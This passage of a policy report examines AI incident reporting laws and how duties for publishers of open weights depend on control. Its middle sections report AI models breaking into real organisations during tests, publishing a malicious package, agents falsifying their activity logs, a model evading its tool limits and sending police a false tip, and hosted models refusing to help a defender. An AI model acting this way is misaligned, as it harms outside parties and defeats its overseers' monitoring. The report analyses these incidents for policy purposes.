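|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | "Critical safety incidents" | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | Confidential; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
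| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Modelled on California's | The developer determines that an incident occurred (December 2025 version) | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | No reports yet |
| AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Serious incidents involving the most advanced models | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
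| Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same | The company learns that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The AI Office | No duty to publish |
| AI Act, Article 73 (effective from December 2027) | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | The provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authorities | No duty to publish |
| Cyber Resilience Act (in force) | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | The manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | A national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Report on trends every two years |
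| NHTSA's order | Crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance | The company receives notice | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser crashes of driverless cars | NHTSA | Published regularly, with some details withheld |

The Code's deadlines depend on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
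- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The first report can be short. The company then updates it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. This works for ordinary software, but if a flaw in a language model has no fix or useful workaround, the final report never falls due. The authorities will still have received the two earlier reports.

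NHTSA's order applies only to crashes, so it did not require a report when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### How the definitions fit published weights

Apart from the Cyber Resilience Act, none of the rules for AI models distinguishes between hosted models and published weights, but some of their definitions work badly once a developer publishes the weights.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes three of them: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The California State Assembly describes a risk as catastrophic if it would kill over 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's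 controls or monitoring "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" (quoted in Goodwin, 2025).

When a developer publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence, nobody needs to steal them, and most changes to them are authorised. The category for unauthorised access therefore doesn't fit if someone fine-tunes the model to help with an attack that kills people. It is also unclear whether the "loss of control" category applies, because the developer gave up control on purpose. The deaths could count as harm from a catastrophic risk, but only if the attack was on a catastrophic scale. A murder could therefore be reportable if the killer used stolen weights, but not if the killer downloaded weights that the developer had released.

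The definition also requires that the developer control or monitor the model that deceives it. This requirement fits a hosted model, or one still in the laboratory, much better than a copy on a stranger's computer.

The report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of the model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The developer does not have to say whether the model's weights are public. An official would want to know this at once, because it largely determines whether the developer can still stop the model or the state has to warn potential victims instead.

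### How providers find out

Robotaxi companies and hosted providers have logs, while a publisher of weights usually hears about an incident from a user, a researcher or the news. The same legal deadline can therefore start at very different times for two companies after similar incidents, and for one of them it may never start.

A carmaker that collects less data can look safer because it reports fewer crashes. In June 2022, NHTSA published its first figures under the standing order. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving advanced driver assistance over about ten months, and Tesla accounted for 273 of them. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they also send crash data to the company. NHTSA warned that other manufacturers might learn of a crash only when a customer complained, so the figures could not show whose cars were safer.

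To help AI companies learn more, Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice lists example methods for monitoring a model after release. Commitment 9, which covers serious incidents, refers back to these methods. Most of them can still be used when a model's weights are published, though some are much less effective.

| Method in Measure 3.5 | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | Through the app or API | Only from people who know which model they are using and choose to write |
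| Reporting channels and incident forms | Available | Available |
| Rewards for people who find flaws | Available | Available, and testers can examine the weights directly |
| Public evaluations and support for outside research | Limited by the access the provider grants | Often easier, because researchers have the model |
| Talking to people the model affects | Available | Available, if the developer can identify them |
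| Watching code repositories, known malware, forums and social media | A supplement to logs | Often the main source |
| Logging inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy | Available | Only on a service the developer runs itself |
| Recording breaches of the rules on use | Through accounts and logs | Through public evidence and complaints |
| Monitoring hidden reasoning | Available | Not available for private copies |

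When a company publishes a model's weights, it loses the methods for finding incidents that cover use systematically. The remaining methods depend on somebody noticing a problem, connecting it with a particular model and making it public. Under Commitment 9, a company should also check police reports, the press and incident databases, and tell users and downstream companies how to report incidents. These steps help, but a criminal who uses a private copy has no reason to report the incident.

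The Code's reporting deadline may not start running when a company learns of the harm, because the company must also learn that its model was involved. Public reports linked a DeepSeek model to the autumn 2026 attacks on South Korean banks. If the attacker had renamed the model and investigators had never identified it, DeepSeek could have read about the attacks without knowing that its model was involved.

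The location of the evidence also matters after the first report. Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later investigation. A provider that hosts its model could destroy evidence by overwriting the faulty version during a quick repair, so it should save that version and the relevant logs first. When weights are published, copies of the original file survive in many places, but the altered copy and the prompts that caused the harm may exist only on the user's computer.

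### What Anthropic found, and when

A company can hold complete logs without knowing what they contain. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs examined.

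The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target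 was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion and might never have learned of it without Anthropic's search.

The first search also missed a case. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation group, Anthropic found more test runs that had been online. In one, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no further cases as severe.

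The false tip to the Philadelphia police took even longer to come to light than the last of the July discoveries. A Claude model filled in a form on a website about unsolved murders, and ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes its opening words, "I may have information regarding this case". Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune reported that month that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

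| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | By 9 September |
| Earliest of the three cases disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | More than two months later | 7 October |

The police received the tip the day the model sent it, but they didn't know a model had written it. Anthropic could have told them if it had checked its records.

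The total delay under any of these laws has two parts:

time until the authority hears = time until the company becomes aware + time the law allows for the report

New York's 72-hour deadline will allow 12 fewer days between discovery and reporting than California's 15-day deadline. The January case went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic identified the three July cases on 24 July and published them on 30 July, so it would have met a 15-day deadline, even though the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill loosely described the deadline as 15 days from the incident. If the law had counted that way, Anthropic would have been months late before it knew there was anything to report.

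Better monitoring could shorten the longer part. In tests after the incidents, Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another new monitor, which examines a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A provider therefore needs to check what a model did on the network as well as the model's explanation of it.

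### When a company counts as aware

OpenAI's case differs because some of its staff saw warning signs early. Casar (2026), a member of Congress writing to Anthropic's chief executive, cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that in late May an internal team observed unauthorised communication between the models. Nobody escalated it as significant. OpenAI disclosed the hack on 21 July.

Under SB 53, the 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", which could mean late May or the point when senior staff understood what the models were doing. The deadline would have fallen in the first half of June on the first reading, but might not have fallen until late July or August on the second. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote a description of New York's law in which the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred.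 That wording would give even more time to a company that is slow to decide.

NHTSA's standing order sets a better starting point for the reporting deadline. A company has notice of a crash once it receives information about it from any source and in any form, including a media report or a customer's complaint, so it can't postpone the deadline by leaving the complaint in an inbox. A similar rule for AI would start the deadline when anyone at the company received facts that described a reportable event, whether or not a manager had labelled it one. This would produce more false alarms, but a company can send a short first report and amend it later, which SB 53 already allows.

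### Which rules covered the incidents

In all of these cases, Anthropic's models acted during tests and internal use, and none harmed a customer through a product. Such incidents can still fall under SB 53, whose report form includes a question specifically about internal use. These fell outside the law because its threshold for harm is so high. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic did not find that the models tried to conceal evidence.

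Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. It also quotes a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, who told legislators on 10 August that OpenAI's hack "did not meet the threshold" either. A spokesperson for the office said the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

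The decision on OpenAI is more debatable than the one on Anthropic. About 700 of its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR's investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. It exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would falsify records. The episode must also have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Officials could reasonably disagree about whether it did, though hundreds of agents attacking an outside company and tampering with the evidence looks like a fair example of what the clause is meant to cover.

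New York's law was not yet in force, and with incident categories modelled on California's it would probably have missed Anthropic's cases too.

The EU's rules come closer to requiring a report. Anthropic has signed the Code, whose five-day category covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, so there is a good case that the break-ins by Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are reportable. However, the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so Anthropic could argue that an intrusion with limited damage falls short of serious harm to property. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. This would leave out the research model, even though it broke into a real company as the released models did.

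The Cyber Resilience Act also fit the case poorly. Its reporting duties had not taken effect when the break-ins happened. They cover vulnerabilities in a manufacturer's own product that a "malicious actor" has exploited, and a model that breaks into a company during a badly configured test may not count as one. Data protection laws may have required the hacked organisations to report stolen personal data, but those organisations first had to learn of the theft from Anthropic.

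Anthropic's July account describes notices to its partner, the affected organisations and the PyPI team, but no report to a public authority. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) states that, for the later and less serious cases, Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every government agency whose website was involved. In these cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a token or fee to reach data, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of one of its own tools. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

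Members of Congress asked Anthropic in a letter how often in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to any government body (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Casar wrote on 2 September that the reply had not addressed the question. A reporting law would have required the company to answer.

### Whether the trigger rewards not looking

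If a reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that never checks its logs never has to report. A more careful competitor finds and reports more incidents, so it looks worse, as Tesla did in NHTSA's figures. Companies therefore have a reason to keep fewer records and search them less often.

Legislators could set the reporting deadline to run from the incident itself, but then companies would sometimes break the law without any way of knowing. This would be especially unfair to someone who had published weights and could not observe the copies. It could also discourage companies from searching old records. Anthropic found the January break-in because it kept looking after disclosing three cases. If it had faced a fine for each old incident it reported late, its lawyers might have advised it not to search further.

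A duty to monitor would address the incentive more directly. A company would have to make reasonable efforts to find incidents, and an authority could penalise it for failing to look, but not for finding an incident late despite a proper search. American courts already use a similar idea when they ask what a seller reasonably should have known about a dangerous product.

The main objection to a monitoring duty is privacy. Hospitals and law firms may choose a hosted service because it stores none of their prompts. A law that required providers to keep and search everything would remove that option and create a large store of sensitive conversations that someone might steal. Providers can reduce the problem by scanning requests automatically as they arrive and keeping only those that suggest serious harm. But even a good filter will sometimes flag a doctor's question about poisons, and a person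 may then have to read it.

The objection is much weaker for a company's own tests. The records of the four break-ins came from exercises that Anthropic had commissioned, with fictional companies and invented tasks. A rule requiring developers to review network activity during such tests would intrude on almost no one, and it could have revealed the April incident within days. Legislators could start with that rule and treat customers' conversations separately.

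A duty to monitor how people use private copies of published weights would achieve almost nothing. A developer could ship the model with software that reports its use, but users could run the weights without that software, and those hiding misuse certainly would. A useful duty would cover what the developer can check: its own hosted version, messages from users, public derivatives, and press and research reports about misuse.

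Outsiders also need a way to report without going through the developer, and California has one. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially. Under SB 53, Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. For published weights, these priorities should be reversed, because a researcher or victim will often know about an incident before the developer does.

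### What authorities have published

NHTSA has published more than any other authority in the table. Its first release, in 2022, included 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. It has continued to publish individual reports that name the company and describe the crash. Researchers can use these reports to follow one company over time, but they need mileage figures to calculate a crash rate.

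California has not yet published any figures under SB 53. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state's first summary is due from 1 January 2027. The summary will be anonymised and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A hospital may learn from it that a model caused a dangerous incident, but not whether the hospital itself uses that model. The summary could be empty, because few events meet the threshold. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

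The Cyber Resilience Act requires the EU's cybersecurity agency to report on trends every two years, with the first report due by September 2028. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish the incident reports it receives. An authority could publish the model's name, the kind of harm and the date without revealing the method to attackers.

California may soon collect more information about AI incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, argues that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A week later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. If legislators adopt these recommendations, which are not yet law, they should make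 unauthorised access to outside systems reportable even when nobody is hurt, and require every report to state whether the model's weights are public.

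## Should duties depend on control?

Most incident reporting laws apply whether or not a company controls the model involved. Recall and patching are harder to treat this way. The argument for lighter duties on companies that publish weights has three steps:

1. Nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do.
2. A publisher of weights cannot recall or patch the copies that other people hold.
3. So a publisher has no duty to recall or patch them.

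The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a draft law, uses similar reasoning to leave open-weight models out of a proposed shutdown rule. It would be unfair to fine a university laboratory for failing to delete a file from a stranger's laptop, but this argument supports a much narrower conclusion than it seems to.

### Giving up control by choice

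The principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible is most convincing when the inability is bad luck. Nobody can blame a carmaker for delivering no spare parts the week its factory burns down, but someone who gambles away borrowed money still owes the debt. A company that publishes a model's weights is more like the gambler, because it gives up control deliberately and knows that it can't get it back.

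Unlike a debtor, who has promised to repay, a publisher of weights has usually promised nothing, and many people download a model precisely because nobody can change it or take it away. An author can't correct the copies of a book that readers already own, and few people think this makes it wrong to publish the book. Giving up control is a fault only if the publisher should have foreseen that it would need that control. A laboratory that releases a small translation model has little reason to expect this, but a company has strong reason to if its own tests show that its model can break into banks' computer systems.

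A publisher can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, even if it was at fault. It can still have a duty to take care before the release and a duty to pay compensation for any harm afterwards, because it is able to do both.

A publisher can also partly recall or patch its model by publishing a corrected version and asking hosts to remove the old one. It can't guarantee the result, but a carmaker's recall counts as a recall even if it misses many cars. The publisher could therefore still have a duty to make a reasonable effort.

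The duties to warn and report are unaffected, since a developer can do both without access to anyone's copy of the model. Someone who accepts all three steps can still expect Alibaba to warn people about a dangerous defect in Qwen.

The argument is also based only on control after release, although the publisher controlled every copy until then. In *Responsibility follows control*, a post on his site dri.es, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, says he thinks responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. The model's developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A company that builds a product on the model controls what data and tools the product can reach, and users control deliberate misuse. On this view, a publisher is responsible for the release but not for everything that a stranger does later.

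Drupal is a useful comparison because its code is free for anyone to copy and change. Its founder, Dries Buytaert, doesn't hold the project responsible when someone uses it to run a fraudulent website. But when someone privately reports a security flaw, Drupal's security team prepares a fix, publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. The team does this even though it has no more control over those websites than a publisher of weights has over downloaded models.

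### Control in the EU's product liability law

Some laws already make a company's obligations depend on control. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires manufacturers to compensate people for harm from a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The harm can be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage or data loss. Businesses can't claim for their own losses.

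Software counts as a product however people get it, so the directive covers a chatbot on a website as well as a downloaded program. It also covers companies that make a product for their own use. A robotaxi company operating in the EU would therefore count as the manufacturer of cars it built but never sold.

A product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, either itself or through someone else. Control also covers changes and added components that the manufacturer authorises others to make or supply.

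Normally, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This protects the maker of a toaster that a later owner rewired badly. The manufacturer can't use this defence if the defect comes from one of the following and the cause was within its control:

- a connected digital service, such as live traffic data for a navigation system;
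- software, including an update;
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe;
- a substantial modification of the product.

Under the directive, no one has to supply updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied a necessary safety update and didn't may have to pay for the resulting injuries. It is not liable on this ground if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

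A manufacturer has another defence if even the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. For a product still within the manufacturer's control, that time includes the whole period of control. A hosted provider therefore has to keep up with research for as long as it runs the model, while a publisher of weights may be able to rely on what scientists knew on the day of release. EU countries can remove this defence for certain products. In the directive, the four exceptions above limit the defence for defects that arise later, although Product Law Perspective, a law firm's blog, describes them as limits on this one.

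These rules may not help publishers of weights much in practice, despite seeming to favour them. Publishers give up most of their control on release, but weights don't wear out or change on their own. If a published medical model recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, that fault was probably in the file from the start, even if nobody noticed for a year. The publisher would then have to show that nobody could have discovered it.

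It is also unclear how much control, in the directive's sense, a publisher gives up. The publisher can post a corrected version at any time, so it arguably keeps the ability to supply updates, though not to install them. Because an open licence authorises other people to modify the model, a literal reading of the directive could also make the publisher responsible for defects that others introduce by fine-tuning. A court would probably reject that reading, because under the directive anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it is also treated as a manufacturer.

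| Situation | Can the manufacturer rely on the defence for later defects? |
|---|---|
| An update makes a hosted model dangerous | No |
| The maker of a toy can update its model remotely but never sends a needed safety fix | No |
| The maker sends the fix and the owner doesn't install it | Probably |
| Published weights contained the defect from the start | No |
| Somebody else's fine-tuning caused the defect | Probably, unless the open licence counts as control |

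The directive doesn't define software, so it is uncertain whether a file of weights on its own is a product. The uncertainty matters less once a company builds the weights into something it sells, because a component can be any item, "tangible or intangible". If the component is defective, an injured person can claim against both the company that sold the product and the component's maker.

Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a software company builds a model released this way into a paid product for clinics, the company, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects.

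Products from before the deadline stay under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them later. If a provider substantially retrains a hosted model in 2027, the new directive will cover it. An unaltered model that Alibaba first offered in the EU in 2025 will stay under the 1985 directive, however many people still use it.

### California's shutdown clauses

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also made a duty depend on control. It would have required developers of the costliest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the duty would not have covered a copy on a stranger's computer.

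The bill was much stricter about what developers did before release. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives, including those they would not control, from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a customer rented enough computing power to train one of these models, the cloud company would have needed to be able to shut down the machines. The bill therefore gave the shutdown duty to whoever could carry it out, and required developers to take care while they still controlled the model.

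Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

California's next attempt was SB 53, now the state's incident reporting law. In July 2025, its author agreed to an amendment that would have required large developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies they "owned and controlled", but would not have required them to have that ability. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the disclosure covered only developers who kept control, because others could not fully shut down an open-weight model "under any circumstance".

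That is a good reason not to require a shutdown, but it does little to justify exempting publishers from a question about one. A publisher could have answered no, and emergency officials would then have known in advance to concentrate on warning and protecting people if the model became dangerous.

The legislature did not enact the amendment. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" but doesn't mention shutdown. The July draft applied this requirement only to models that the developer controlled, a limit that isn't in the enacted version. A large company that publishes the weights of a covered model therefore has to explain how it would respond to an incident it can't stop by switching the model off. This is arguably a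 better result than the amendment would have produced.

### When giving up control saves money

If the duties to recall and patch apply only to copies a company controls, the company can avoid them by giving up control. Suppose a company has trained a model and thinks there is a 25 percent chance that it has a serious defect. These invented figures compare hosting with publishing under a rule that requires a publisher only to post a notice:

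| | Hosted | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with or without a defect | $2 million | $0 |
| Cost of the remedy if there is a defect | $20 million | $0.2 million |
| Expected cost to the company | $7 million | $0.05 million |
| Harm to other people if there is a defect | $40 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm to other people | $10 million | $25 million |
| Total expected cost | $17 million | $25.05 million |

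The expected cost to the company is:

expected cost = monitoring + (chance of a defect × cost of the remedy)

Hosting the model costs the company $2 million + (0.25 × $20 million), or $7 million. Publishing it saves the company $6.95 million but adds $15 million to the expected harm to other people, because many copies never receive the fix. The company gains by publishing unless hosting would earn it at least $6.95 million more before these costs.

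A large company that earns billions from a hosted service usually won't give it up to save $7 million. The saving matters more to a company with little hosted revenue to lose. Companies also have other reasons to publish weights, such as attracting developers.

Tying duties to control could also affect smaller design decisions. A toymaker could leave out the update channel for the model inside a toy. Under the Product Liability Directive, it might then be liable for fewer later defects because it couldn't supply updates. The Cyber Resilience Act's update duties will make this harder from December 2027, but only for security flaws. Leaving out the channel may still reduce the toymaker's liability when a toy gives children dangerous advice without an attacker's involvement.

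Making companies pay for the harm would reverse the incentive and give them a reason to keep control. In the example, hosting would then cost the company $17 million and publishing about $25 million. The Product Liability Directive partly does this, because a publisher can be liable for a defect that was in the weights from the start, and can't stop further injuries by switching the model off. But many losses would still fall on other people. A bank can't use the directive to recover money lost in a cyberattack, and a victim may never discover which model caused an injury.

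Legislators could also require more of publishers before release, while publishers still control every copy. If those duties cost about as much as the post-release duties that publishers escape, a company would have less reason to choose release over hosting just to avoid its obligations.

### What heavy duties could destroy

Duties that ignore control can be just as harmful. Suppose a regulator required every publisher to show that 60 percent of the copies of its model had received a correction, roughly the share carmakers achieve in recalls. No publisher could comply, because nobody knows how many copies exist, so the only safe choice would be not to publish.

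Many companies fear rules that would have this effect. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) compares open-weight models with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the letter asks the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It argues that open models strengthen competition, keep customers from depending on a single provider and give defenders the same kind of tools as attackers.

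The letter began with 25 signatories. Willison (2026) counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed later. The list shows that this view is widely held in the industry, but many signatories also profit from open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. Meta and Mistral AI publish weights, and the venture capital firms that signed invest in companies that use them.

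Releasing weights still has benefits. Researchers can use them to test whether safeguards survive tampering, and a hospital with capable engineers can retrain its own copy to correct unwanted behavior without waiting for the developer. Some people also told the NTIA that publishing weights is protected speech, so the US government could face a constitutional challenge if it restricted publication.

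One of the best examples is OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack because leading American hosted models refused to process the evidence. Those models couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Their providers' control over the safeguards normally helps to prevent misuse, but here it kept Hugging Face from using the models to respond to the attack.

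Control also lets a provider take away a model that people depend on. A US government directive led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5. If customers had already downloaded the weights, the directive could not have disabled their copies. Willison thinks this episode makes the letter's concern about government limits on open models reasonable.

These benefits are strong reasons to reject a duty to correct a fixed share of copies, or a blanket ban on publishing. They are much weaker reasons to reject a duty to post a warning, which takes little effort and doesn't stop anyone from using the model. Drupal's security team publicly warns its users, and anyone is still free to copy and change the software.

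### Marginal risk

In 2023, a policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University proposed a way to judge whether an open release is too dangerous. ComplexDiscovery describes its central idea, marginal risk: policymakers should ask how much danger the release adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology, such as web search. In other words:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

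The NTIA took a similar approach in a July 2024 report, which advised the US government to monitor the evidence instead of restricting open weights immediately. One part of the report, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, compares restriction with monitoring and with promoting openness. Restrictions might make it harder to develop a biological weapon, for example. But the danger would remain if other countries kept publishing similar models, and restrictions might push American research and investment abroad.

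The concept prevents policymakers from blaming a new model for harm that would have happened without it. However, each release changes the baseline for the next. Moonshot could say that Kimi K3.1 Pro added little danger because a DeepSeek model was already slightly better at hacking, and the next developer could point to both models. Each model in a series could pass the test because it is only a little more capable than the last, even if the series as a whole greatly increases the danger.

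SB 53 partly avoids this problem. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore use the exclusion if the information is available in a library or through a search engine, but not if it is available only from a rival's chatbot.

A fair comparison of released and hosted models also has to include how long a fault would last, not just what each model can do. In July 2026, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored about three points below the strongest closed model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A hosted provider can block an attacker's account or correct a dangerous fault within days, but nobody can do either for every copy of K3. Because of this loss of control, publishing K3 could add risk even if people could already use a slightly better hosted model.

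Marginal risk can help decide whether to restrict a release, but it is a poor guide to what a publisher owes afterwards. If a published model gives bad medical advice, but no worse than its rivals give, its marginal risk may be close to zero. A clinic that uses the model would still want to know which advice to check.

### Equal safety, unequal control

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the best-known critic of the July letter, did not want to ban open weights. He has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes him calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed safety testing for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed.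 Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the debate, since it sells access to hosted models that compete with free ones.

Buytaert, who supports open weights, reaches a similar position. He would normally let developers publish, with obligations for each person or company that controls part of the process. He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that publishing would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had become that dangerous, but he thought one eventually would. Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argued in 2025 that a model's degree of openness should depend on a risk assessment and on how safe the developer can show it to be.

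MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that publishing a model's weights should not lighten its developer's duties at all. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, regards publication as a separate business decision that doesn't change the need to reduce risk. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. He argues that it would make no sense to test that version less thoroughly just because anyone could download it.

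He also answers the objection that safeguards on published weights are pointless because people can remove them. He says people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or get around them by training another model on its answers. This shows that removable safeguards can still be worth having, but it understates the difference between closed and published models. A hosted provider can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning request or close the customer's account, while a publisher can do neither once someone has the weights.

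If a publisher and a host must make equally dangerous models equally safe, the publisher may need to do more before release, because the host can make up for a weak safeguard with monitoring and later corrections. This is nearly the opposite of the conclusion that a publisher has lesser duties because it has less control.

MacCarthy accepts that mandatory safety reviews need a ban on models that fail them. He thinks this could work because people would need a platform like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a large cloud company to run them, and American law can reach both. He is too optimistic about determined users, since Mistral AI released a model through BitTorrent and smaller models run on ordinary computers. But a ban would keep a dangerous model out of most businesses, which have to consider their customers and lawyers. MacCarthy sees companies and computers outside American jurisdiction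 as the main difficulty, and wants the United States to negotiate common limits with China.

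## Duties before release and duties of others who hold copies

Lawmakers can require more of a publisher before release, while it still controls every copy, and more of the platforms, cloud companies and businesses that hold copies after release. EU law already does a little of both. The United States has begun to review some models before release, but apparently not open-weight ones.

### Deciding whether to release a model

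The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how a company that signs it should decide whether to release one of the most advanced models:

1. The company sets measurable risk tiers in advance, based mainly on what a model can do. It must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
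2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It adds a safety margin, partly because people may get round the safeguards or switch them off.
4. Under Measure 4.2, it goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. But the company has to decide beforehand, so it can't easily raise the limit as a launch date approaches.

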